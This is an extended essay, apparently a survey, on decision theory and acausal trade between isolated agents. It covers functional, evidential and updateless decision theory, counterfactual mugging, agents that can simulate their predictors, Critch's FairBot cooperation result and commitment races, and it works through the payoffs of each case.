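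Kollin's proposal also has the same weakness as evidential deals. In the example with approximations, A does better to keep once it works out what the ideal theory recommends, just as it did after learning its disposition. Kollin explicitly assumes that no such knowledge screens off one agent's output from the other's. He also warns that agents with little computing power may fail to cooperate because they don't notice the correlation or don't account for it properly.

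### When do two agents run the same function?

Kollin's argument depends on a narrow view of what counts as the same function. Schwarz raises a difficulty for a broad view. On his interpretation, an agent following FDT considers what would happen if FDT *in general* recommended an act, which would change the choice of everyone who follows FDT in the same situation. He imagines a man who is certain that having children would make him miserable, but believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably never have existed. The man prefers a miserable life to none, so FDT recommends that he have children.

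One commenter replies that the father must have reasoned the same way about the grandfather, and so on back to some ancestor who had no such reason to have children. If every generation is certain to decide alike, the case is impossible. Schwarz answers that he meant the match between father and son to be probable rather than certain. The example also assumes that the man ignores the fact that he already exists, so someone who rejects updatelessness could reject the verdict. But the example shows that a broad standard of sameness can tie an agent to choices she would rather disregard.

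In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), MacAskill argues that many good predictors don't run anything like the agent's function. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. FDT would treat this as a statistical correlation and recommend taking both boxes. Abram Demski, who works on such theories, suggested that defenders of FDT could accept this result. MacAskill replies that they would then lose much of their original motivation for FDT, because the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor makes her forecast.

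That reply is persuasive against someone who wants to take one box in every Newcomb problem. A functional theorist can consistently say that forecasting from nationality is more like the lesion case than the twin case. For trade, this means that A has a reason to give only if B's forecast depends on A's reasoning, however reliable B is.

MacAskill also objects that there is no sharp line between a statistical regularity and a prediction. If a physical process makes some people likely to take one box and also puts money in their boxes, FDT recommends taking both. If instead an agent observes the process and puts the money in whenever the process indicates a one-boxer, FDT presumably recommends taking one box. But if we gradually simplified the agent into a mechanism, at some point a tiny physical change would reverse the recommendation.

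If dependence comes in degrees, a sudden reversal is less strange. A's score for giving would fall gradually as B's model of A became cruder, and A would stop giving once that score fell below the score for keeping. EDT has the same kind of threshold. But Yudkowsky and Soares measure only how often an otherwise faithful model makes a mistake. They don't say how to measure the extent to which a crude mechanism computes A's function.

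MacAskill's deepest objection is that there may be no fact about which function a physical system computes. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. If the sign has its usual meaning, the foreign calculator computes the negative of each answer, but if it has the opposite meaning in that country, the two calculators compute the same thing. MacAskill thinks that only an arbitrary choice of interpretation settles which function the calculator computes, and that FDT's recommendations therefore depend on such a choice.

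A functional theorist can answer this example without deciding what the sign means. Either way, a fixed rule links the two displays, and anyone who knows the rule can work out one from the other. Similarly, A needs to know what B will physically do if F is "give", whatever B's internal symbols mean. MacAskill's further point, that on most accounts of computation a physical process runs very many algorithms at once, is harder to answer. Part of the American economy might happen to match A's decision function under some interpretation, and A would then have to suppose that the economy changes whenever F does. To exclude such matches, the theory needs an account of which interpretations count.

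Demski replies that Yudkowsky and Soares left FDT vague partly on purpose, as an umbrella term for a family of theories. He considers updateless decision theory a clearer example because it clearly defines success as the highest expected utility by the agent's own prior beliefs. He also thinks that rival theories are indeterminate in similar ways, and that EDT has serious trouble with programs that can prove too much about their own acts. But he says his standard of success applies to single-player problems and does not cover games with several players or uncertainty about logic, whereas an acausal deal involves both.

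### Partners with different goals

Even two ideal reasoners may face different questions. The same function can give different outputs for A's and B's goals and situations, just as identical calculators show different numbers for different sums. In the donation game, the two agents' situations are mirror images, so both can describe the problem as "I can give up 1 so that the other gains 3." The agents in Oesterheld's example, one of whom cares only about suffering and the other about art, have different options and different reasons for choosing them, so setting the output for one agent's situation doesn't automatically set it for the other's.

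Kollin suggests that ideal reasoners could solve this by choosing a single policy for both positions: "If I am player 1, cooperate; if I am player 2, cooperate." Both would then be answering the same question, and A's answer would settle what B does. But A has to choose this policy as if it did not know which player it was, and then follow the policy when it does know.

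## Keeping a deal after learning one's own position

Learning its own position often makes no difference to A. If A learns that it is player 1 while both players still have to choose, A's giving is as strong a sign that B will give as it was before. Other discoveries do matter. The table shows A's expected total, averaged over any coin toss, in three versions of the donation game.

| Situation | EDT, updateful FDT | Updateless EDT, FDT | CDT, updateless CDT |
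|---|---|---|---|
| A and its copy both choose without knowing what the other does | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A coin decides which copy can give, and each learns the result | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A learns what B did, and B gave only if it predicted that A would then give too | 0 | 2 | 0 |

### What A learns before it chooses

When neither agent knows what the other does, A has no observation to set aside, so EDT and updateful FDT can already recommend giving.

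Even then, the deal can fail if the positions are unequal and a copy knows its own. Suppose a coin toss decides which copy can give up 1 to provide the other with 5, and which can give up 0.2 to provide the other with 0.6. Before the toss, a policy of giving in either position has an expected value of 0.5 × (5 + 0.6) − 0.5 × (1 + 0.2) = 2.2 for each copy. If A then learns that it has the larger gift to make, it would be giving up 1 to receive 0.6, so it doesn't give. B can foresee this, so it doesn't give either. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* notes that updatelessness strengthens the case for cooperation, because it arguably makes many interactions more symmetrical.

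Suppose that the coin decides which copy can give at all, and that giving, as usual, takes 1 from the giver and adds 3 to the recipient. Before the toss, the policy "give if able" is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 to each copy, and a policy of keeping is worth 0. Then A learns that it is the one who can give. Because B can't give, A expects −1 from giving and 0 from keeping, so an evidential decision theorist keeps. Even if A's giving is excellent evidence that B would have given had the coin fallen the other way, A gains nothing from that, because it knows the coin didn't. An updateful FDT agent keeps for the same reason. An updateless agent gives, because it still judges the policy by its value before the toss.

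The copies need not be exact. If A's adopting the policy raises by *s* the probability that B adopts it too, the policy's expected value before the toss is 0.5 × 3*s* − 0.5. This is positive if *s* is above a third, the same threshold as in the ordinary game.

Being updateless does not alone make an agent give. An updateless causal reasoner still keeps what she has, because she treats the probability that B would give if able as fixed, whatever she chooses.

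A may also learn what B did, perhaps by calculating it. Suppose B gives only if it predicts that A will give on learning of the gift. Once A knows that B gave, giving leaves A with 2 and keeping leaves it with 3, so every updateful theory recommends keeping. But B foresees this and doesn't give. If B's prediction is right with probability *r*, the policy "give if B gave, otherwise keep" is worth 2*r* and always keeping is worth 3(1 − *r*), so the policy is better when *r* is above 0.6. If B is 90% reliable, the values are 1.8 and 0.3. The threshold is two-thirds when A cannot tell what B did. It is lower here because A gives only if B gave.

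An updateless agent still uses what it learns, but it responds in the way that looked best before it learned it. Under this policy, for example, it keeps the deal if it finds that B kept the deal.

### Counterfactual mugging

The standard example of a choice like the one facing the copy who can give involves only one person. In *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), Vladimir Nesov imagines a visit from Omega, a completely honest being who can predict people's decisions. Omega says it has tossed a fair coin and is asking for $100 because the coin came up tails. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have paid $10,000, but only to someone it predicted would hand over the $100 on tails.

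Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the toss, paying loses $100 and gains nothing. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, CDT and EDT recommend refusing and updateless decision theory recommends paying.

Nesov adds stipulations that rule out simpler reasons to pay. Omega will never return, so paying can't improve the player's chances next time. She hears of the game only after the coin has landed, so she can't commit to paying beforehand. The coin falls the same way in nearly all branches of the quantum multiverse, so almost nobody receives the $10,000.

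A commenter on the post offers a more familiar case. While you are out, a friend spends $100 to buy you one of the last two tickets in a lottery with a $10,000 prize. He picks the wrong ticket and asks you to pay him back. Most people would probably do so, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. Other commenters point out two differences from the post's case. You will deal with a friend again, and he might have given you a winning ticket even if you were not the sort of person to repay him.

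### If the coin falls both ways

Without Nesov's stipulation about the multiverse, an updateful agent may have a reason to pay. Suppose that 1,000 pairs of agents play the donation game in different places, and a separate coin decides who can give in each pair. Each pair has one agent with A's values and one with B's. A learns that it can give. If it cares about its values everywhere, and all these agents decide alike, its giving is evidence that everyone who can give does so. A's values then gain 3 in about 500 pairs and lose 1 in the rest, for a net gain of about 1,000, or an average of 1 per pair.

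An updateful evidential decision theorist therefore gives, and does as well on average as the policy "give if able" was expected to do before the toss. A has updated on its own coin toss, but the coins elsewhere still land both ways.

Julian Stastny observes in *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) that this reasoning works even for someone "born into" the problem, who never had a chance to commit herself. (UDT is updateless decision theory.) It does not work for an ordinary causal reasoner, whose act has no effect on what happens elsewhere, or for an agent that cares only about its own total, which still falls by 1.

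The agent also has to be confident enough that the coin falls the other way somewhere. Suppose A has credence *c* that each pair tossed its own coin, and credence 1 − *c* that a single toss decided the result for every pair, so that only agents with A's values can give. Giving gains 1 per pair if the coins are separate and loses 1 per pair if there was only one toss. Its expected value is therefore 2*c* − 1 per pair, and A gives if *c* is above a half. An updateless agent gives regardless of *c*, because before the toss the policy "give if able" had an expected value of 1 per pair on either hypothesis.

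A large universe can also give an agent a reason to return a gift after learning that its partner gave. Once A knows that B gave, A's response is no longer evidence about B's act. But it may be evidence about how agents with B's values respond elsewhere when they learn that partners with A's values gave. A can therefore return B's gift without being updateless. A loses this reason if it also learns how those agents respond, or learns so much about itself that its choice is no longer evidence about theirs.

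To keep the deal, an evidential agent that cares about distant places needs to be updateless only if the coin's other outcome doesn't actually occur anywhere, or if learning its own position has removed the correlation between its choice and the other agent's.

Keeping a deal is more complicated when an agent's observations are also evidence about how many agents like it exist. DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) discusses a puzzle from Briggs in which scientists toss a coin and put Beauty to sleep. They wake her once if the coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she can't tell the wakings apart. In one version with stakes that fit the puzzle, they offer her a bet beforehand that wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails. At each waking they offer another bet, which loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails.

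The first bet looks good because the coin is fair. When Beauty wakes, she may think tails is twice as likely as heads, because tails produces twice as many wakings. If she also treats accepting now as evidence that she accepts at any other waking, the second bet is worth about $1.67 to her (2/3 × $12 − 1/3 × $19). She then accepts every bet she is offered and loses $2 however the coin lands.

Critics say she counts the extra waking twice, once in the probability of tails and once in the winnings. An agent in a large universe could double-count in the same way if it concludes from its own existence that agents like it are common, and then multiplies the gains by their number. This can't happen in the example of the 1,000 pairs, because A knows how many pairs there are.

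DiGiovanni does not think the puzzle refutes updating. If Beauty could commit before the experiment, she would commit to taking only the first bet. Otherwise, she should act on what she believes when she wakes, and by those beliefs the second bet is a good one.

### Commitments and plans

An agent that knows about a deal in advance can often secure it without being updateless. Nesov mentions a contract with a third party under which the player loses $1,000 if she refuses Omega's request. Once she has signed, paying Omega $100 costs her less than refusing, whichever decision theory she follows.

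When the partners are isolated, A benefits from signing such a contract only if its signing is evidence that B signs too. If two evidential decision theorists are exact copies and both can sign a contract before the coin toss determines who can give, each should sign, and each can then expect the full 1.

Making a separate contract for every possible deal is impractical, so Stastny describes a general commitment, in which an agent resolves to handle every future problem as it would now commit to handling it if it knew about the problem. He calls the result "Son of X", where X is the theory the agent held when it made the commitment. A former evidential decision theorist who has made this commitment pays Omega even if Omega made its prediction beforehand, because her decision to commit is evidence about what Omega predicted. But if Omega tells her the bad news before she commits, a commitment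 made afterward gives her no reason to pay.

Resolute choice is a related idea from philosophical work on plans carried out over time. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* credits it to McClennen (1990) and Gauthier (1997). A resolute chooser carries out a plan because it was the best plan when she made it. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will want later and plans around that. When a coin decides who can give, a sophisticated evidential decision theorist predicts that she would refuse to give, so she doesn't plan on the deal. She never breaks a plan, but she gets nothing, whereas resolute copies can each have an expected payoff of 1.

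A resolute chooser still needs a plan to carry out, and Nesov's player never made one. If she follows the plan she *would* have made, she is being updateless.

*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* describes keeping the deal as "cooperating with your past self". It treats honouring an earlier point of view as separate from decision theory, although doing so leads to the same recommendations. This view may be easier to accept than a theory that requires people to ignore what they know. It is most convincing when a past self made a promise or relied on one. It is less clear what Nesov's player owes to a past self who had never heard of Omega.

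DiGiovanni holds that evidential decision theorists should commit themselves when they can, and should refuse to pay if they are born into the problem. He sees no inconsistency in this, because under EDT an agent should choose the best act available. Committing is available only before the toss, and an agent who has committed can no longer refuse.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski gives a reason to be dissatisfied with this. He argues that a decision theory is in some sense inconsistent if it recommends switching to a different one. A commenter on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* adds that updateful agents who can rewrite themselves will often choose to become updateless, so most agents in the universe may be updateless. The commenter thinks it would be strange if updating were correct but almost no agents did it.

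Neither point settles the matter. People often have good reason to make themselves follow a rule that will sometimes lead to bad choices, if they can't get its benefits any other way. If updateless agents are common, that would show that becoming one early is beneficial, but not that someone who is still updateful and already knows how the coin fell has a reason to pay.

### Accepting a known loss

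The most natural objection to paying Omega is that the player knows exactly what each act will bring. In his critique of functional decision theory, MacAskill turns this into a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that an agent who is certain what she will get from each option should choose the one that gives her most. An updateless agent violates this principle when it pays Omega or gives to a partner it knows has nothing to give.

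Defenders of updatelessness reply that an agent should want to be the kind that pays, and that it can only be that kind if it pays when the time comes. This is hard to dispute before the toss. But the objector can accept that a disposition to pay is good and still deny that acting on it is rational, much as causal theorists do about taking one box.

Another reply is that agents who pay do better on average. An updateful agent can answer that this average includes an outcome she knows didn't happen, and whether that outcome should count is what is in dispute. DiGiovanni says the world in which the coin landed the other way doesn't exist. He can't refute someone who takes it as a basic principle that decisions should be best by some earlier set of beliefs, but he sees no reason to accept that principle.

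Some defenders of paying try to avoid this problem with a symmetrical game. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, then pays $10,000 if the player would also have paid on the other result. Someone who always pays gains $9,900 every time, and someone who always refuses gets nothing, so comparing them doesn't require averaging over outcomes that didn't happen.

This is a good argument against treating one's choice on heads as unconnected with one's choice on tails, but a weaker argument against updating. An evidential decision theorist who sees heads still doesn't know whether Omega will pay her. Handing over the $100 is strong evidence that she would have done the same on tails, and so that the $10,000 is coming, so she can pay without being updateless. In Nesov's original problem, she already knows that she will get nothing, so she lacks this reason to pay.

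### Which beliefs to go back to

An updateless agent also needs a prior, the beliefs it uses to judge its policies. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* traces the probability of a half in Nesov's calculation to Omega's statement that the coin was fair. But the player heard about the coin and its result in the same conversation, so there was never a time when she knew about the game but not how the coin had landed. To calculate the value of paying, she has to use some of what she knows now and ignore the rest, and it isn't obvious what to keep.

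The choice of prior can reverse A's decision. Suppose A's prior gives it a probability *g* of being the one who can give. Before the toss, the policy "give if able" is then worth 3(1 − *g*) − *g* = 3 − 4*g*, which is positive only if *g* is below three-quarters. If A's prior made both agents equally likely to be able to give, the policy is worth 1, so A gives. If it made A 90% likely to be the giver, the policy is worth −0.6, so A does not give. If B uses a different prior from A's, the two updateless agents may fail to make a deal that looks good to one of them.

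A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* shows that unlikely-sounding possibilities can matter too by imagining No-mega, a being who pays $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Let *p* be the prior probability of meeting No-mega rather than Omega. Being disposed to pay Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*), and being disposed to refuse is worth $10,000 × *p*, so refusing is the better policy if *p* is above about a third.

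One reply is that the player can stop worrying about No-mega once Omega has appeared. Only an updateful agent could say this, because an updateless one judges its policy from before the meeting. Other commenters reply that a being who rewards refusal is no more likely than one who rewards payment, so the two roughly cancel. That seems reasonable for beings nobody has any evidence about, but it is an assumption about the prior that an agent with different beliefs could reject.

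If an agent becomes updateless through a general commitment, its prior is whatever it believed when it made the commitment. Stastny finds this kind of updatelessness relatively unproblematic, but it gives the agent no reason to set aside anything it already knew when it committed. If an agent instead adopts updatelessness as a basic principle, Stastny considers it an open question how to choose the prior.

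### Deals among agents who might not have existed

If an agent can decide based on beliefs it never held, it might decide as if it didn't know that it would exist. Some people have proposed a universal agreement on this basis, in which every agent would promote a compromise among the values of all possible agents, weighted by how probable each agent was before anyone knew which of them would exist.

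Suppose a coin toss decides whether the world will contain A or B, and whichever exists can give up 1 so that the other's values gain 3. Before the toss, the policy of giving has an expected value of 1 by either agent's values, the same as when both agents exist and the coin decides which one can give.

Armstrong, in *Acausal trade* (2017), argues that A should nevertheless keep what it has. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that thinks about such problems early enough can expect to profit from becoming one that pays. A has no such opportunity, because it knows from the first moment of its existence that it exists, so joining the agreement is never profitable for it. Armstrong compares the agreement to insurance against non-existence, which an agent could buy only after it no longer needed it. He also asks why anyone should serve radically different and stupid values just because Omega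 says there was an even chance of being born with them.

Armstrong allows that an existing agent may profit from the agreement if a large network of others enforces it, or if the agent might be a simulation run before the real one came to exist. The agreement also makes sense if the worlds in which the other agents exist are real and the agent cares about what happens there. But he says this is ordinary acausal trade, because such worlds are no different in principle from parts of our own universe that we can never affect.

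This argument is persuasive if updatelessness is justified by what an agent gains from adopting it. It won't persuade someone who thinks an agent should simply make the decision that is best according to the most impartial prior. That person will say that A's existence is one more thing A has learned, like the result of a coin toss.

This has some merit. Treutlein's two agents miss a bargain because each takes its own existence as evidence that its values are common. If both judged the bargain without using the fact that they exist, they would agree. But Armstrong's question still applies, since neither agent was ever in a position to hold beliefs that left out its own existence.

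He also extends the argument to an agent that does exist but has never thought about counterfactual mugging until Omega tells it that the coin came up tails. He says this agent has been lucky and has no reason to undo its luck. He compares it to an agent that is briefly unsure whether 17 × 19 is 323, which should do the multiplication rather than rush to commit itself while still unsure. Whether an agent should be updateless about facts of arithmetic is a separate question, which matters most when one agent can calculate much more than the other.

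### What deciding in advance can cost

Learning new information can leave an updateful agent worse off, because a partner who predicts how it will respond can take advantage of that. An updateless agent avoids this problem by choosing its responses before it learns anything new, but it may choose poor ones.

Both failures can occur in the deal in which Alice pays $1 to give Bob $5 and he transfers part of it to her. Suppose Bob will transfer whatever he predicts Alice will insist on, as long as he still gains. Alice then does best to insist on nearly all of the $5. To avoid this, Bob might resolve, before he thinks about Alice any further, to transfer no more than $2, while Alice might resolve to take part only for $4 or more. Each expects the other to give way, so each resolution looks best under that agent's own prior, but together they rule out any deal. If Bob had been willing to learn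 that Alice wouldn't accept less than $4, he could have transferred that amount and kept $1.

Agents with such priors also have a reason to commit as early as possible, before they learn something that would make them give in. But the earlier they commit, the less they know about what they are committing to.

An updateless agent does not have to stay ignorant. Its policy can be to learn all it can and respond to most of it, ignoring only the discoveries that a partner could exploit. But the agent has to decide in advance which discoveries those are. If its prior is wrong about that, it will respond to things it should have ignored, or ignore things it should have responded to. If it waited until it had all the information before deciding what to ignore, it would be updateful again.

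An agent can also update on some kinds of information but not others. Stastny mentions "open-minded" updatelessness, in which an agent revises its policy when it becomes aware of possibilities it had overlooked. This guards against the most naive commitments, but the agent still has to judge which discoveries count as new possibilities.

The problem is less serious for simple deals. In the donation game the gift has a fixed size, so the agents have nothing to negotiate. To adopt "give if able", A needs only a rough idea of how likely it is to be the giver and how strongly its policy is correlated with B's. The more terms a deal leaves open, the more an updateless agent depends on what it believed about its partner when it chose its policy.

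## Deals between a stronger and a weaker reasoner

An updateless agent can disregard the result of a coin toss because it chose its response before the coin landed. Facts an agent works out for itself are harder to disregard, which causes problems when one partner in a deal can calculate what the other will do.

In April 2010, Gary Drescher proposed a version of Newcomb's problem, known as "agent simulates predictor", that shows the difficulty. Slepnev (2011) published it with a formal model in *Example decision theory problem*. In a comment on that post, Drescher credited Wei Dai and others, who had already discussed prisoner's dilemmas with a similar problem.

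The predictor in this version has too little computing power to follow the player's reasoning in detail, so it reasons in general terms about what someone with her decision theory and abilities would do. The player can follow every step of the predictor's reasoning. She works out whether it filled the opaque box, treats the answer as settled, and takes both boxes because that brings $1,000 more. The predictor foresees this and leaves the box empty, so she gets $1,000. If she hadn't been able to work out the prediction, her choice would still have been evidence about it, and she could have left with $1,000,000.

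### How the donation game goes wrong

Suppose that A can run B's reasoning from start to finish, while B can reason about A only in general terms. B gives if and only if it predicts that A will give. The deal then fails as follows:

1. A runs B's reasoning and finds out whether B gives.
2. A treats B's act as a known fact, so its probability is the same whether A gives or keeps.
3. Keeping is better by 1 whether B gives or keeps, so A keeps.
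4. B can't run A's reasoning, but it can see that A will keep whatever A finds out about B.
5. B therefore keeps its own unit.

Both agents end with 0, although neither was wrong about the other. If A had been unable to run B's reasoning and had thought B's prediction was 90% reliable, A would have given. B could have foreseen that too, and both would have ended with 2.

The predictor can foresee the player's choice even if the player treats the forecast as independent of that choice, though a commenter on Slepnev's post suspects a contradiction. A, the player, holds B's act fixed when it compares its options, and B, the predictor, correctly predicts what A will do as a result.

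Another commenter argues that the problem is ill-posed because a predictor should respond only to the player's strategy (what she would do on each observation), not to the theory that led her to it. She could then compare strategies by how the predictor responds to each, and would take one box. This restriction is reasonable in some settings, but it doesn't suit an isolated partner, because B knows little about A except what kind of reasoner it is likely to be and so has to base its prediction on A's theory.

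### Why the usual theories don't help

An evidential decision theorist gives only if her act is evidence about B's. Once she has calculated B's act, her own is no longer evidence about it, so she keeps. She might still give if her act is evidence about what other distant partners do, but a strong enough reasoner could calculate their acts too.

A functional decision theorist might do better. If her model contains an arrow from the output of her own function to B's prediction, then setting that output to "give" makes B give too. But if she has already calculated that B keeps, then to follow the arrow she has to imagine that a calculation she knows to be correct came out differently. Yudkowsky and Soares give no general rule for when to do this. If she instead holds fixed what she has calculated, she keeps, just as an evidential decision theorist does.

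An ordinary updateless agent can have this problem too. In the earlier example, it returned B's gift even after learning that B gave, because it had chosen that policy while its prior still gave some probability to each of B's acts. But B's program can have only one output in a given situation, so if A knows the program, it can derive the output from what it knew at the start. If A does this while it is still comparing policies, the result affects the score of every policy. Giving then scores 1 less than keeping, and A has no earlier judgement to rely on.

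This problem is even worse for an ideally rational agent, as decision theorists usually define one. Such an agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so its prior already includes B's act.

### Trusting a forecast without calculating it

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* makes the problem precise with two systems of axioms. One is Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. The other is ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, which is stronger and can be used to prove that Peano arithmetic is sound. The player looks for a proof that one of her acts brings $1,001,000, then a proof that one brings $1,000,000, then $1,000, then nothing. She performs the first act for which she finds such a proof.

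In the version where she does badly, she can search through proofs of any length in Peano arithmetic, while the predictor searches through proofs in ZFC up to a fixed length. She can therefore trace the predictor's entire calculation. If the box is full, she proves that taking both boxes gets her $1,001,000. If it is empty, the best she can prove is that taking both gets her $1,000. She takes both either way, and the predictor can prove this in a few steps, so it leaves the box empty.

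Now suppose they exchange methods. The player can no longer trace the predictor's calculation, but she can prove that it will predict one-boxing if and only if she takes one box. She therefore proves that one-boxing will get her $1,000,000, so she takes one box. The predictor proves that she will do this, so it fills the box.

The player succeeds in the version where she has less computing time but has grounds to trust the predictor. A commenter on the post suggests that a player without such grounds may be right to take both boxes. An extra axiom stating that the predictor's reasoning is consistent could provide them. However, a commenter on Slepnev's post points out that if the player and the predictor each had such an axiom about the other, both systems would be inconsistent. This complicates trade, because A and B must each choose and predict the other's choice, so each needs grounds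 to trust the other.

### Agents that act on proofs

FairBot, the program that cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, avoids this difficulty because it doesn't have to assume that its opponent's reasoning is consistent. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* shows that two FairBots can cooperate, although at first sight they should both defect because each needs a proof about the other. Critch had asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do, and all of them got it wrong at first.

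The argument uses Löb's theorem, which says that if one can prove from a set of axioms that a statement *would be true if it were provable*, then one can prove the statement itself. Take the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If it has a short enough proof, each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, which makes the statement true. One can prove this from FairBot's code, so by Löb's theorem the statement itself is provable, and the FairBots find a proof and cooperate.

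The original theorem concerns proofs of any length, but a real program has to stop searching at some point. Critch proved a version for proofs of limited length, which implies that two FairBots cooperate if their limit is above a certain threshold.

The two limits don't have to be equal. Critch calls an agent fair, roughly, if it cooperates whenever it finds a proof within its limit that its opponent will cooperate. Any two fair agents cooperate if both limits are above some threshold, even if A can search for proofs a million times as long as B can. Each must also search for longer proofs when its opponent has a longer program. The agents can have different code, unlike an earlier kind of program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself and so defects if a programmer adds a comment to one copy.

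A difference in computing power doesn't have to prevent a deal. In the donation game, if the stronger agent A maximises its payoff given everything it knows, it will keep once it has proved that the weaker agent B gives. If A is instead a fair agent, it gives when it has the same proof, and B can foresee this without retracing all of A's reasoning because A's response follows from a simple rule.

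Following the rule has drawbacks. FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, so it gives up a unit it could have kept without losing anything. If B's limit is too low, B finds no proof that A will give, and the deal fails however powerful A is. Critch's agents can read each other's source code, but agents in distant parts of the universe would have to infer it, which may be impossible for all but the simplest designs.

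The theorem also doesn't prove that A should be fair. Someone writing a program to play against a FairBot has good reason to make it cooperate, because a FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. But if A has never adopted this rule and has calculated that B gives, an updateful theory still recommends keeping.

### Deciding before thinking further

A could leave its extra computing power unused, just as it might have reason not to look at its own disposition. If A gives without calculating and B foresees this, both get 2.

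For the deal to work, A has to avoid calculating what B will do until A has acted. But A has to think for a while to discover that B exists and might want to trade, and by then it may already know what B will do.

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski 2017) suggests that the agent choose its policy at an early stage, then think as much as it likes before carrying the policy out. The agent uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. At an early stage, the algorithm hasn't yet worked out the predictor's forecast, so it can still treat the forecast as correlated with the agent's choice.

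The choice of stage matters a great deal. Suppose A is considering a policy of calculating B's act and returning B's gift if there is one. As before, this policy is worth 2*r* and always keeping is worth 3(1 − *r*), where *r* is the probability that B predicts correctly. A's preferred policy might change as it thinks:

| What A has worked out | Returning a gift scores | Always keeping scores | A's choice |
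|---|---|---|---|
| Very little, so it puts *r* at 0.55 | 1.1 | 1.35 | keep |
| Roughly how B reasons, so it puts *r* at 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.3 | return a gift |
| That B gives | 2 | 3 | keep |

A therefore has to choose its policy at a stage when it knows enough to recognise a good deal but not enough to know how its partner will act. Demski asks whether there is a principled way to find this stage, but leaves the question open. A could decide even earlier how long to think before choosing the policy, but it would then be making its most important decision when it knows least.

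### Ignoring what one has calculated

A more ambitious approach is logical updatelessness, in which an agent treats the results of its calculations as an ordinary updateless agent treats its observations. Suppose Omega, the predictor in counterfactual mugging, uses a distant digit of π instead of a coin and asks for $100 if the digit is odd. Before calculating the digit, an agent might think odd and even are equally likely, and so favour paying. A logically updateless agent still pays after working out that the digit is odd.

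*Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* calls logical updatelessness one of the central open problems in decision theory, and compares it to the problem of a limited agent who wants a more powerful one to do its bidding. An agent facing a coin toss can write down in advance what it will do on heads and on tails, but an agent about to start a long calculation can't list everything it might discover. It has to hand control to a later self who knows more mathematics, and choose that self's program without being able to foresee everything the program will do.

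Such an agent also needs a prior over mathematical claims, including false ones, which is even harder to choose than an ordinary prior. A would have to be ignorant of what B's program does but still know enough arithmetic to recognise that the deal is worth having. There is no obvious way to separate the two, since one can often derive B's act from facts that A needs for other purposes.

It would be simpler to be updateless about observations but not about calculations. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and it would still take one box in transparent Newcomb. It would miss some deals with weaker partners, but it could recover part of this loss by committing early to the deals it foresaw.

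The drawback is that observation and calculation are not always distinct. Suppose A runs a model of B on a separate machine and learns a mathematical fact by reading the result on a screen. If this counts as an observation, A can stick to its earlier policy and reciprocate B's gift. If it counts as a calculation, A gives nothing in return and the deal fails. It seems odd for the deal to depend on whether A runs the model on a separate machine or does the calculation itself.

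### Commitment races

Deciding early can protect a deal, but it can also prevent one, as Alice's and Bob's rival resolutions did. Suppose A and B can gain 4 units in total if they agree on how to divide them. Each can insist on 3 or remain flexible. If both are flexible, each gets 2. If only one insists, the other works this out and accepts 1, which is better than nothing. If both insist, they make no deal and each gets 0.

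An agent does best when it insists on its terms and the other stays flexible, so each has a reason to fix its policy before it has modelled the other. This is a commitment race, and it resembles the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. One driver can force the other to swerve by throwing her steering wheel out of the window, but if both do this, they crash.

Let *p* be the probability that B insists. A's expected payoff is 3(1 − *p*) from insisting and *p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 − *p* from being flexible, so insisting is better if *p* is below a half. If each agent thinks the other will insist with probability 0.3, each expects 2.1 from insisting and 1.7 from being flexible, so both insist and get nothing.

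This calculation treats B's decision as independent of A's. If A is an evidential decision theorist and thinks B will decide exactly as it does, insisting is worth 0 and being flexible is worth 2, so A has no reason to race. Copies can avoid the problem this way, but two agents with very different abilities may have little reason to expect to decide alike.

Being the weaker reasoner can be an advantage. If B can't work out what A has decided, A's decision can't influence B, but A can see what B will insist on and has to adapt. The stronger reasoner has the advantage in other games, such as rock-paper-scissors, where a player who can calculate the opponent's move wins every time. In the basic donation game, neither agent gains by committing first to keeping, because a partner who gives only in return will then keep too.

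A could resolve never to give way to a partner who insists only because it expects A to give way. If enough agents did this, insisting would no longer be worthwhile. The agents would still have to agree on which division is fair, and those who decide this before learning about each other may decide differently. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, doubts that being updateless would drastically improve bargaining between several agents. Greater intelligence might not help much either, since it may make agents better both at finding fair agreements and at finding ways to claim a little more.

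### What the weaker party can know

The weaker reasoner, B, can't calculate what the stronger one, A, will do, but A can predict B's choice very accurately. If A is the kind of reasoner that returns gifts, B's giving is therefore almost conclusive evidence that A gives as well. B still has to judge how likely A is to be that kind of reasoner.

Suppose B thinks that a share *h* of strong reasoners would give if they calculate that B gives and keep if they calculate that B keeps, and that the rest always keep. If B follows EDT, giving is worth 3*h* − 1 and keeping is worth 0, so B gives if *h* is above a third.

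B has to estimate *h* without having met a strong reasoner. It can't follow all of A's thinking, but it may find a short argument that A would also find and act on. A has a reason to rely on such an argument, because B can't foresee a choice that depends on a long calculation. But there are short arguments for both returning and keeping. One is that a strong reasoner does better if it is predictably willing to return gifts. The other is that keeping is better by 1 once A knows what B does.

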